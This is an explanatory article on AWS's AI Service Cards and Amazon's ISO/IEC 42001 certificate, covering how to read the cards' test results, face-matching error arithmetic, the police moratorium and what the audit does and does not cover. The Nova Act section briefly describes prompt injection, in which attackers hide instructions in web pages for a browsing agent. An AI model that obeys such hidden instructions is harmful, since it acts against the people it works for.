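# AWS AI Service Cards and Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certification

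## What the cards and the certificate are

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its customers rent computing power and ready-made software, including AI services that compare faces, transcribe speech, read identity documents or generate text. A customer who builds on one of these services can see its inputs and outputs but depends on AWS's documents for most other information about it.

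An AI Service Card is a public document that AWS writes about one AI service or model. It covers intended uses, limits, design, test results and advice on deployment. Since November 2024, AWS has also held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. Schellman Compliance, an outside audit firm, issues the certificate, which covers how AWS manages its AI work.

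AWS presents both as evidence of responsible AI, but they cover different things. A hospital can't learn from the certificate how often Amazon's speech recognizer mishears its doctors, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for speech recognizers. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page, the standard contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organization governs its AI work. Auditors check whether the system exists and whether people follow it. A company could pass and still sell a mediocre product, or sell a good one without having such a system. A card does contain specifics about a product, but the reader has to rely on AWS for their accuracy.

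The certificate has authority because the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body, accredits its issuer, Schellman, as competent to audit against the standard. According to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate for the standard. The certificate initially covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use Amazon's own Nova and Titan models and models from other companies; the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business; the document reader Textract; and the transcription service Transcribe. Customers do not become certified by building on those services, though AWS suggests that its certificate may make their own certification easier.

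### Forerunners

The cards follow a form that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a short document with every trained model, under nine headings that included intended use, evaluation data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to report performance separately by group (by age, sex or skin type, for instance) and for combinations of groups, because a single accuracy figure can hide a group of people for whom the model works badly. They filled in two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that scores comments for toxicity.

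Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM made a parallel proposal, *FactSheets*, first circulated in 2018. They based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in other industries use to declare that a product meets stated requirements. Each FactSheet documents an AI service, because a service may chain several models together, with further processing before and after, and good figures for each part do not guarantee that the whole will behave well.

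Like FactSheets, AWS's cards each describe a service, and most of their headings resemble those of model cards. AWS credits neither in its launch post, but it is reasonable to infer from the form and timing that the cards descend from both. They also share a limitation with both, which is that the party with something to sell writes the document. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creators.

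### From three cards to the Nova models

AWS (2022) launched the first three cards on 30 November 2022, during re:Invent, its annual conference. They covered face matching in Rekognition, Textract's AnalyzeID feature (which extracts data from identity documents), and the transcription of recorded US English in Transcribe. Each card's title is narrower than the product's name. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study guide on a personal blog, sensibly attributes this to differences in accuracy between capabilities. The face-matching card gives a buyer no evidence about anything else Rekognition does.

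The reasons that AWS gave in its launch post were about customers. They wanted to know that AWS had developed its technology responsibly, they wanted guidance on using it responsibly themselves, and they wanted it to benefit the people at the far end, their own users. The post's two authors, Vasi Philomin and Peter Hallinan, do not mention the long public dispute over Rekognition. They defined transparency as giving people enough information about a system to make informed choices about using it, and they divided the card into four parts:

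1. basic concepts of the service or feature
2. intended use cases and limitations
3. design considerations, with example test results
4. guidance on deployment and on getting the best performance

They also acknowledged that the published results are "just a starting point" and that customers should test repeatedly on their own data. They gave the example of a company that wants to transcribe an international neuroscience conference. The Transcribe card covers general vocabulary, so the company would need to add scientific terms, and the card's figures would be a weak guide to the company's results.

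By December 2026 AWS had published at least the following cards after the first three:

- In 2023, a batch that included Titan Text, Amazon's own text-generating model. Transcribe's toxicity detection also acquired a card at some point after the launch.
- In December 2024, AWS announced five cards at once. One covered three of the first Nova models together (Micro, Lite and Pro). The others covered the image generator Nova Canvas, the video generator Nova Reel, the older Titan Image Generator, and Titan Text Embeddings, which turns text into numbers for use in search.
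- In 2025, AWS revised some of these. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* card applies to the model as of 2 July 2025, and AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* card to the model as of 16 July. Nova Premier, a larger model, shares the card for Micro, Lite and Pro, according to Barking Iguana.
- In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* card, for a model that does for images and video what Titan Text Embeddings does for text.
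- In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* card and AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* card, both dated 2 December. Nova 2 Sonic, a speech-to-speech model that Amazon launched the same day, has a card too.

The contents of the cards changed along with their subjects. In 2022 AWS sorted its responsible-AI concerns into six dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, robustness, governance, and transparency. By the December 2024 batch, it had added two more: safety, which it defines as preventing harmful output and misuse, and controllability, the ability to steer a system toward its design goals. It had also widened robustness to "veracity and robustness", which includes the correctness of outputs. These changes address concerns about generative systems, which could explain how to make a weapon, for example, while a face matcher only gives a score for a pair of photographs.

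The Nova Act card differs further from the earlier ones because it covers an agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf to do things like fill in forms or make bookings. The card includes limits that did not apply to the services in the 2022 cards, such as a maximum of 100 steps per task and 30 minutes per browser session. It also includes advice on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. AWS warns that parts of the card do not apply to the separate developer tools on Amazon's Nova website, which are also called Nova Act, so readers have to check which product is being discussed.

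### Current models with and without a card

Several of the cards now describe products that Amazon is discontinuing. In July 2026, Amazon was retiring Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas to concentrate on a single new frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). AWS's *Nova Premier* page in the Bedrock documentation lists the model's end of life as 14 September 2026 in one place and "no sooner than" 31 October 2026 in another. A retired model's card still has some value for an auditor reconstructing a decision made with that model. For a new purchase, the relevant cards are those for Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Act and the older single-purpose services.

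It is harder to tell which current models lack a card. The main doubtful case is Ergo, presumably the frontier model that the Nova retirements made room for, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December 2026. Amazon released Ergo with open weights, so anyone who accepts the license can download it and run it on their own hardware. Ergo has a model card on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but it is unclear whether it also has an AI Service Card. Not having one would make some sense, since a service card describes something that AWS operates, and whoever runs a downloaded model is responsible for it.

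A service card for Nova 2 Pro is also unconfirmed. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) offered the model only as a preview, with early access for certain customers. The same is true of Nova 2 Omni, which is now among the retirements. A buyer can check the index of cards on AWS's *Resources that promote AI transparency* page, and should ask the account manager in writing about any model missing from it.

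### Documents easily confused with a card

Amazon uses the term "model card" for at least four things that are not AI Service Cards. The one on Hugging Face is easy to tell apart. The others can all be about the same model, and Nova 2 Lite is a good example.

As of April 2026, the *Amazon* page in AWS's Bedrock user guide had entries for sixteen Amazon models. AWS calls each entry a model card, but the entries are specification sheets. The one for Nova 2 Lite lists the launch date, the types of input the model accepts, the amount of text it can take in at once (a million tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one), sample code, and a long table of regions. The table shows that Bedrock would route requests from London to data centers anywhere in the world, with no option to keep them in the UK or in Europe. The entry links to the service card for information on how Amazon developed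 the model and how well it performs. AWS's model cards therefore leave out most of what Mitchell and colleagues meant by the term.

Amazon's researchers write the Nova technical reports. The second-generation report, titled "Technical Report and Model Card", covers the Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic models together. It gives benchmark scores and comparisons with other companies' models. If Pro and Omni have no service card, buyers can fall back on this report. But a technical report is a poor substitute for a service card on what buyers most need to know, which is what uses AWS does and does not intend and what it expects customers to do.

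SageMaker Model Cards are a tool that customers use to document their own models, whereas AWS writes the AI Service Cards itself. The two are easy to confuse, partly because AWS launched them at the same conference. SageMaker is AWS's platform for building and training models. If a software vendor uses it to fine-tune Nova 2 Lite, training the model further on the vendor's own data, AWS's service card no longer fully describes what the vendor sells, because AWS tested the model before that training. The vendor could fill the gap with a SageMaker Model Card, but the vendor, not AWS, would then be vouching for what the card says.

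Readers can also confuse a service card with Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, because both deal with safety. The framework, published around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is a company policy on severe risks from Amazon's most capable models, such as help with building chemical or biological weapons. Amazon describes it as a complement to its work on the eight dimensions. Separate reports, such as *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), apply the policy to particular models. Amazon's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme under which AI developers describe their practices, refers readers to the service card for Amazon's general testing methods and to the safety framework for dangerous capabilities.

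The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Amazon put the summary for Nova 2 Lite on that model's service card, as AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* page notes.

### Card and certificate compared

A product can have a card, be covered by the certificate, or both. Textract and Transcribe had both from November 2024. Rekognition had one of the first three cards but was not among the four services AWS named when it announced the certificate.

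| | AI Service Card | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | AWS | Schellman Compliance |
| Who checks it | AWS, which names no outside reviewer | Schellman audits AWS; the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman |
| What it covers | One service, feature or model, or a few related models | AWS's AI management system, for the services within the certificate's scope |
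| How often it is renewed | No fixed schedule; AWS revises it in response to feedback and changes in the service | Every three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between |
| Who can read it | Anyone, on AWS's website, without an account | AWS customers, through the compliance portal AWS Artifact; AWS also lists its certified services on its website |

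## How to read an AI Service Card

It makes sense to read a card in the order AWS wrote it, because the release date and intended uses come first, and a card for the wrong release or use isn't worth finishing.

### From release date to deployment advice

Near the top of each card, AWS gives the date of the release that the card describes. In July 2026, the *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* card still described the release of 27 November 2023. Face Liveness checks that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, mask or fake video. The card records no changes since that release, although AWS notes there that it regularly updates the software kits customers build into their apps. A buyer should ask which version is running now and whether anyone has repeated the tests on it.

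Buyers need to compare the intended uses literally with their own plans. In the face matching card, AWS excludes images too blurry for a human to recognize the face, which rules out a good deal of security footage. Some technical limits determine who can use the product. Face Liveness needs a screen of at least 4 inches that refreshes 60 times a second, so a bank whose customers own cheap phones should check those phones first. For Nova 2 Lite, AWS lists more than 200 supported languages but intends the model's guardrails, the filters that block harmful content, for only 15 of them, which do not include Polish.

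The design part explains what the service does and where the customer's own system takes over. Face matching finds the face in each image, turns it upright, converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector, and compares the two vectors. It returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer decides whether that score means the faces belong to the same person.

A reader needs to know who ran each test, on how many examples of what kind, and at what setting. The Face Liveness card gives most of this information. iBeta, a US testing laboratory accredited by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made 900 attempts to fool the service with things like printed photos and videos on laptops, then 750 more with harder fakes such as silicone masks. At a threshold of 50, the service rejected all of these and accepted all 550 attempts by genuine users. Because AWS gives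 the counts, a reader can estimate how high the true failure rate could be. When *n* attempts produce no failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for the 750 harder attacks.

iBeta's public letter allows a further check. Borgstrom (2023), in *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter*, confirms the result for the 750 attacks and names the phone, a Samsung Galaxy S21. For the rate at which the service turned away genuine users, the letter refers to a final report, so the public letter backs only half of what the card gives for that test. Both documents also concern attacks held up to a camera. The card has no figures for injection attacks, in which a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds in a deepfake, though AWS markets the feature for those too.

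Mistakes in a card are also worth noticing. In the Face Liveness card, AWS writes that its development process takes steps to "decrease" the rates at which the service accepts real users and rejects fakes. Both are success rates, so AWS must mean "increase". The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that nobody has read the card closely in a long time.

The privacy paragraph may not clearly state a default that the buyer has to change. Rekognition customers "can opt out" of having AWS train on their content, which means they are included until they opt out. Under its Service Terms, AWS may also store such content outside the customer's chosen region. Nova 2 Lite customers do not need to opt out, because AWS does not train its Bedrock models on customers' prompts or outputs.

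The deployment advice at the end is best read as a list of tasks AWS leaves to the customer. In the face matching card, these include setting the threshold, adding human review where a decision affects someone's rights, and retesting from time to time.

### Rekognition face matching

The card for face matching describes the release of 30 October 2024. AWS suggests example similarity thresholds of 95 for checking identities, where someone may be trying to cheat, and 80 for sorting photos and video, where the same person can look very different across images. These are scores, not probabilities, so a threshold of 95 does not mean that 5% of matches are wrong. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

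Other AWS pages give different thresholds. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99 wherever accurate matches are important, such as when checking an employee's face against a badge, which would call for 95 under the card. The software's default is 80, according to *Comparing faces in images*, and several sample programs on that page set the threshold to 70. A developer who copies one of those programs gets a much looser system than the one in the card's test results.

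Those results also come from iBeta, which used well-lit photographs with no blur and nothing covering the face, and divided them into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the lowest true match rate in any group was 99.97185%, and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. In the group with the lowest rate on each measure, the service therefore missed about 2.8 of every 10,000 pairs that showed the same person, and wrongly matched about 1.2 of every million pairs that showed different people.

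These figures are excellent for a login check, which compares one face with one stored photo. About 28 out of 100,000 genuine logins would fail, and an impostor who tried their own face would get through about once in 800,000 attempts.

False matches are more likely when searching a large collection, because each search compares the person's face with every face in it. One search of a million faces would produce about 1.2 false matches on average. If the person is in the collection, the search also returns one true match, so a given match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the person isn't there, every match is false, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* advertises searches of live video against tens of millions of faces. At 20 million, the same rate would produce about 24 false matches on average for each person searched.

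This arithmetic depends on three assumptions: that the customer's images are as good as iBeta's, that the worst group's rate applies to everyone, and that comparisons are independent. The third is certainly false to some degree, because a person with a common-looking face will match several strangers.

The five decimal places also suggest more precision than the card supports, because AWS gives no sample sizes. A single miss among 3,552 pairs would produce 99.97185%. If that is what happened, the true miss rate in that group could be as high as 16 in 10,000. The non-match figure requires at least about 800,000 comparisons, but 1,300 photos of different people are enough if each is compared with all the others.

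### The ACLU test and the reply to it

The best-known outside test of Rekognition predates the card. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 to build a database of 25,000 arrest photos and search it for every member of Congress at the default threshold of 80. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reported that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. People of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress.

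Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold, but it gave two different figures for the right one. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said Amazon guided police to use at least 95, while a company blog post said 99. Amazon also ran its own version of the test at 99, with 850,000 faces instead of 25,000, and The CCTV User Group quotes Amazon as finding no misidentifications.

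Amazon was right about thresholds, but police did not have to follow its advice. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, describes a police client in Oregon whose system returned the five closest faces, however low their scores. Amazon had helped design that setup and at first defended it.

The ACLU's result and the card's false match rate are not directly comparable. Comparing 535 members with 25,000 photos makes about 13.4 million comparisons, which at the card's rate of 1.2 false matches per million would give about 16 false matches. This is close to the ACLU's 28 only by coincidence. The ACLU used a threshold of 80, while the card's rate is for a threshold of 95. The software versions are also six years apart, and the ACLU counted people, whereas the card's rate is based on pairs.

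Such a calculation can be far off, as a repeat of the ACLU's test shows. About two years after the ACLU, the technology site Comparitech searched for 1,959 American and British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photos. Comparitech's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* reports an average of 32 members of Congress wrongly matched at a threshold of 80, slightly more than the ACLU found. At a threshold of 95 there were no false matches, although the card's rate would predict about 235. This is partly because the card's rate is for the group with the highest error rate. It may also be because iBeta compared people with others of the same gender and skin tone, who look more alike than two people picked at random. The calculation can still show how errors grow with the size of a collection, but it can't predict the number for a particular one.

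Comparitech could not measure missed matches because its database contained no photos of the politicians. Any system can reach zero false matches if the threshold is high enough, but it can miss true matches as a result. The card has results only for a threshold of 95, so a customer who follows Amazon's advice to use 99 has no published figure for how many true matches the system would miss.

### The moratorium on police use

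AWS states in the card that it has a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations, and refers readers to its Service Terms. Amazon began the moratorium in June 2020 for one year and extended it indefinitely in May 2021, according to ACLU of Washington (2021). The terms, as updated on 11 May 2026, still include the moratorium, with no end date.

The moratorium is narrower than a ban on all police use. It applies to "police departments" in connection with criminal investigations, and exempts searches for missing persons. Section 50.8, just before it, sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that do use face matching in criminal investigations. For instance, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. AWS would have little need for these rules if the moratorium covered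 every such agency. The terms define a law enforcement agency but not a police department, so it is uncertain whether the moratorium covers a federal body like the FBI. Computer Weekly asked Amazon about this, but the reply did not settle it. Amazon said that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that nothing the Department of Justice had disclosed showed the FBI violating it.

Whether Amazon has kept to it is also disputed. A former employee alleged in a UK lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's face matching to British police, which Amazon denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The wording does not cover military use. When leaked documents indicated that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition, AWS said it had no visibility into customers' workloads, according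 to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

The moratorium is Amazon's own policy, and Amazon can end it by editing a web page. In September 2026, US lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorize federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Until such a law passes, an auditor should save a dated copy of section 50 of the terms along with the card.

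### Nova 2 Lite

A language model is harder to test than a face matcher, because most prompts have no single right answer. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS gives three safety results, all from its own private sets of prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Safe responses | Unsafe responses implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed to draw out harmful answers, such as on self-harm | 6,400 | Over 98% | Fewer than 128 |
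| Toxic, such as insults or gore | 8,500 | Over 95% | Fewer than 425 |
| Designed to draw out biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% | About 59 |

The result for toxic prompts applies to the model together with its "end-to-end guardrails", so it may not hold for a customized version that runs elsewhere.

AWS omits much of what readers need to interpret these numbers. It does not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests or see how hard they were. It gives no results for other models on the same prompts, so readers cannot tell whether 98% is good. It also gives no error margins. Chance alone could shift the bias result by about one percentage point in either direction, even if the 1,400 prompts resemble what real users will type.

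The card doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, which may be the omission that matters most to an ordinary business. A model that refused every request would score 100% on all three tests but be useless. AWS says it also tests with harmless prompts, so it presumably has this figure.

Other parts of the card describe a test but leave out its result. To measure robustness, AWS rewords each prompt slightly without changing its meaning, and counts the model as correct only if it gets every version right. This is a good, strict test, since a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each of ten versions right would pass only about 90% of the time, but AWS gives no score. AWS also sees "no indications" that the model increases access to information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats beyond what internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts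 offer, again without giving figures. Readers who want evidence for this need the separate report under Amazon's safety framework.

Readers can also learn from comparing a card's sections. Under explainability, AWS recommends chain-of-thought techniques, which get a model to write out its steps, to customers who want to understand how it reached a conclusion. But when a customer turns on the model's extended reasoning, the reasoning appears only as "redacted", though the customer still pays for it. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because a customer can leave extended reasoning off and ask for the steps in the answer itself. But those steps are more generated text, and may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. On the hard problems for which AWS recommends extended reasoning, an auditor can't see the reasoning. To its credit, AWS advises customers who need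 the reasoning for auditing to consider this carefully.

### What AWS leaves to the customer

AWS has a serious argument for publishing so few numbers, which is that performance depends on the customer's inputs. In the face matching card, AWS imagines two companies that both compare selfies with passport-style photos. One uses phone cameras held at arm's length in good light, and the other uses a camera over a doorway. Their error rates will differ even if both do everything right, so a single accuracy figure would mislead at least one of them.

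Variation between customers is a good reason not to promise an accuracy figure and to insist that customers run their own tests, but it does not justify leaving out the details of tests that AWS or iBeta has already run. If anything, it makes those details more valuable, because a customer needs the sample sizes, the type of images and the results at several thresholds to judge whether its own case resembles the test. Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation for the omissions, since AWS published the number of attempts for Face Liveness.

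Customers also bear much of the legal responsibility. Under the Service Terms, they must give their users privacy notices and obtain any necessary consent, including from people who appear in images. AWS does not intend its AI services to make clinical decisions on their own or to be used in critical systems whose failure could injure someone, and it makes the customer liable for such uses. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS calls safety a shared responsibility but requires customers to test the finished application from end to end, and to test the model again if they fine-tune it.

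### Testing a service on one's own data

AWS offers testing advice in each card, and the procedure below adds some statistical precautions to it.

1. Decide what counts as an error and what each kind of error costs, and set a pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Collect inputs from the place where the service will run, such as the actual doorway camera, and label them with the right answers. For a language model, include harmless requests that sound sensitive (a nurse asking about overdoses, say), so that wrongful refusals show up.
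3. Split the data in two. Choose the threshold or the prompt wording on one half and measure errors on the other. AWS suggests trying thresholds "until satisfied", but doing this on a single set gives flattering results.
4. Use enough data. Three hundred matching pairs without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. A claim of less than one false match per million takes around three million comparisons without an error.
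5. Count errors separately for each group of users, with the same threshold and image rules for everyone.
6. For a language model, have several people judge each answer, since they will often disagree.
7. Record the release, the date and the settings. Run the test again when AWS changes the service or when the inputs change.

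## How to read the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The certificate's value to a reader depends on what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, how the audits work, and which parts of AWS the Schellman auditors examined.

### What the standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the standard in December 2023. Its main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company that already has a system for either can extend it to AI. The text in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) comes down to this:

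| Clause | What the organization must do |
| --- | --- |
| 4. Context | Work out what its AI systems are for, what its own role is, whose expectations matter, and where the management system begins and ends |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibility for the system |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, plan how to assess and treat risks, and set objectives |
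| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments planned under clause 6 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, run internal audits, and have management review the results |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements, and deal with their causes |

Clauses 6 and 8 cover two kinds of assessment. In a risk assessment, the organization compares the risks of its AI systems with criteria it wrote itself. In an impact assessment, it identifies, evaluates and addresses the systems' effects on individuals, groups and societies. The two overlap, but an impact assessment starts from the people affected, such as a patient whose accent the transcription service handles badly.

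Annex A adds a list of controls, or measures for managing risk, from which organizations can choose. The Art of Service, a commercial compliance site, puts the number at 38. According to AWS's *New compliance guide available*, their topics include AI policies, resources, impact assessments, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, and relationships with suppliers and customers.

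An organization doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. Its statement of applicability must list the controls it considers necessary and justify each inclusion or exclusion. Two companies with the same certificate may have chosen different controls, so a buyer should ask AWS for its statement as well as the certificate.

### What an auditor checks

One of the Annex A controls requires an organization to determine what the users of an AI system need to know and to provide that information. For AWS, a service card is obvious evidence of this. An auditor who picked Transcribe would want to know who decides what goes into its card, who approves it, and what triggers an update. The auditor would then look for records showing that people followed the procedure when the service last changed. If the procedure called for a review and nobody did one, the auditor could record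 a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unfulfilled requirement.

A high error rate on the card would not be a nonconformity in itself, but accuracy can still come up in an audit. Clause 9 calls for monitoring and measurement, and the standard's definition of performance includes the results of AI systems as well as those of the management system. If AWS had set a target for Transcribe's error rate, an auditor could ask whether AWS measured against it and what it did after missing it, but the target would be AWS's own choice. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows robustness and safety in Annex C, but only among objectives that an organization might adopt.

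### Who audits whom, and when

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman but does not audit AWS itself. Like other certification bodies, Schellman earns fees from the companies it audits, which is one reason to have a board oversee it. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first body ANAB had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. AWS announced its certificate about two months later.

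An initial audit normally has two stages. Auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organization is ready, then use interviews and records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Surveillance audits typically follow every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A fuller renewal audit comes at the end of the three years, which for AWS should be around November 2027.

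When Schellman first certified AWS, there was no finished standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems. ISO (2025) published one, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It sets requirements on auditors' knowledge, conflicts of interest, defining the scope and the length of audits, and includes a template for the certificate. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. BSI is the British standards body and also sells certification. Its *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new.

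AWS's next audit took place only four months after ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Accreditation boards usually give certification bodies time to adopt new rules, so Schellman may not have been following them yet. A buyer can ask AWS or Schellman which rules applied.

### AWS's record so far

Patil reported that AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings in November 2025, a year after announcing the certificate for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. That is a good result, but a surveillance audit covers less than the initial audit, and "no findings" means only that the auditors recorded no problems in what they examined.

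The second surveillance audit was due around November 2026. As of early December, AWS does not appear to have announced a result or any change to the four services. The lack of an announcement means little so far, because AWS did not announce the previous result until 26 February 2026, according to AWS News Feed (2026).

Amazon launched the first Nova models in December 2024, just after AWS announced the certificate. It launched Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, just after the first surveillance audit. Auditors may have examined the process that produced Nova 2 Lite, but there is no publicly reported audit since its release.

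### Checking the certificate

1. Download the certificate from AWS Artifact, which is in the AWS Management Console. A regulator or researcher without an AWS account can start with Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which is searchable by company, certificate number and standard.
2. Check the standard, the issuer and the dates. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which that certification body issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a useful guide to the layout. It has an original certification date, an expiry date exactly three years later, and the version and date of the statement of applicability. AWS's certificate should name Schellman and ISO/IEC 42001:2023.
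3. Find the service in the scope. AWS refers readers to the certificate itself for the list of covered services. A buyer of Rekognition's face matching should assume that it is outside the scope unless the current certificate includes it.
4. If the service is Bedrock, find out which activities the scope covers.
5. Make sure that any other list of certified services is for the same standard.

The hardest thing to check is whether the certificate's scope covers the development of Nova and Titan or only the running of Bedrock as a hosting service. If it covers only hosting, the auditors had reason to look at matters like monitoring and the handling of misuse. If it also covers development, they had reason to look at how Amazon chose the training data and tested the models before release. AWS's announcements don't make the scope clear on this point, but a reader can look in the scope itself for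 words like "development" or "design" next to "operation" or "provision".

The part of Amazon named in the certificate also matters. If the scope covers only part of a company, the standard's definitions limit "organization" to that part and "top management" to the people who run it. An Amazon team that trains Nova models could therefore be outside the certified organization. If the wording is unclear, a buyer can ask AWS in writing whether its data and life-cycle controls apply to the training of the model in question. For another company's model on Bedrock, the buyer needs evidence from that company, since AWS's auditors would have little access to how it trained the model.

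The fifth check guards against mistaking services certified under other standards for services certified under ISO/IEC 42001. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* page, last updated on 25 February 2026, lists more than 150 services, including Rekognition. The page covers ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and several other standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Patil's post about the surveillance audit makes the mistake easy because it directs readers to this page for a full list of services certified "under ISO and CSA STAR". The auditor's name helps to tell the certificates apart, because EY CertifyPoint audits AWS for the standards on that page, as AWS noted when it added services in August 2025.

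### Why customers do not inherit the certificate

A customer needs its own certificate because the standard covers how each organization manages its own AI work. A hospital that uses Transcribe for doctors' notes has its own patients, staff and legal duties, and AWS can't assess what happens when a nurse acts on a misheard dose. The hospital would need its own AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessment and internal audits. In its May 2026 compliance guide, AWS likewise leaves customers to define their own scope, put controls in place and show an auditor that they conform.

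The hospital can still use the AWS certificate for Annex A's controls on suppliers, as reasonable evidence that it chose a supplier with a working AI management system of its own. But the hospital has to decide for itself whether a transcription service is suitable for recording doses.

### How much the certificate is worth

AWS describes certification as independent third-party validation that it is taking "proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI. In AWS's original announcement, Tim Tutt, a vice president at the data company Snowflake, said the certificate gave Snowflake confidence in how AWS develops and deploys the services. That confidence has some basis, because Schellman's auditors can see internal records that hardly any customer will see, and the firm could lose its accreditation if they do the job badly.

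The audit report isn't public, which is a problem for buyers. AWS has announced the outcome of the surveillance audit, but not which services the auditors sampled, how many days they spent or what evidence they relied on.

AWS also had considerable influence over what the auditors would examine. Under clause 4.3 of the standard, an organization sets the boundaries of its own management system. This is normal and does little harm to readers who check the scope, but it allows a company to leave out a troublesome product and still advertise a certificate. Rekognition, long disputed for its use by police, was not among the four services covered. There is no evidence that AWS left it out because of the dispute, and AWS may have started with the services its customers asked about most.

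The more basic objection is that a good process can produce a poor product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a certificate of this kind as evidence of a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not as evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A-LIGN's disclaimer on the Automation Anywhere certificate similarly rules out any suggestion that the company's products or services are certified. By that standard, AWS's phrase "accredited certification for AI services" is imprecise, because Schellman certified a management system that covers four services, not the services themselves.

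*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for AI that controls physical machines. It takes an audit result as given and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's technical safeguards. The paper applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Buyers of an AWS service have to assemble a similar technical assessment from the service card's test results and tests on their own data.

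Process evidence has one advantage over test results, which only show how a service performed on a certain day. A management system makes it more likely that someone will repeat the tests after an update and act on bad results. The certificate is therefore a fair reason to believe that AWS regularly reviews the risks of the services it covers, though a weak reason to choose an AWS service over a competitor's.

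### Standing under the EU AI Act

The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Under Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), that presumption comes from following harmonised standards whose references are in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to the legal requirements those standards cover. When the presumption applies, public authorities bear the burden of proving that a product does not conform, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

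On 13 March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001, without changes, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. This makes it a European standard, but it is not "harmonised" under the Act until its reference appears in the Official Journal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still classes it as not harmonised.

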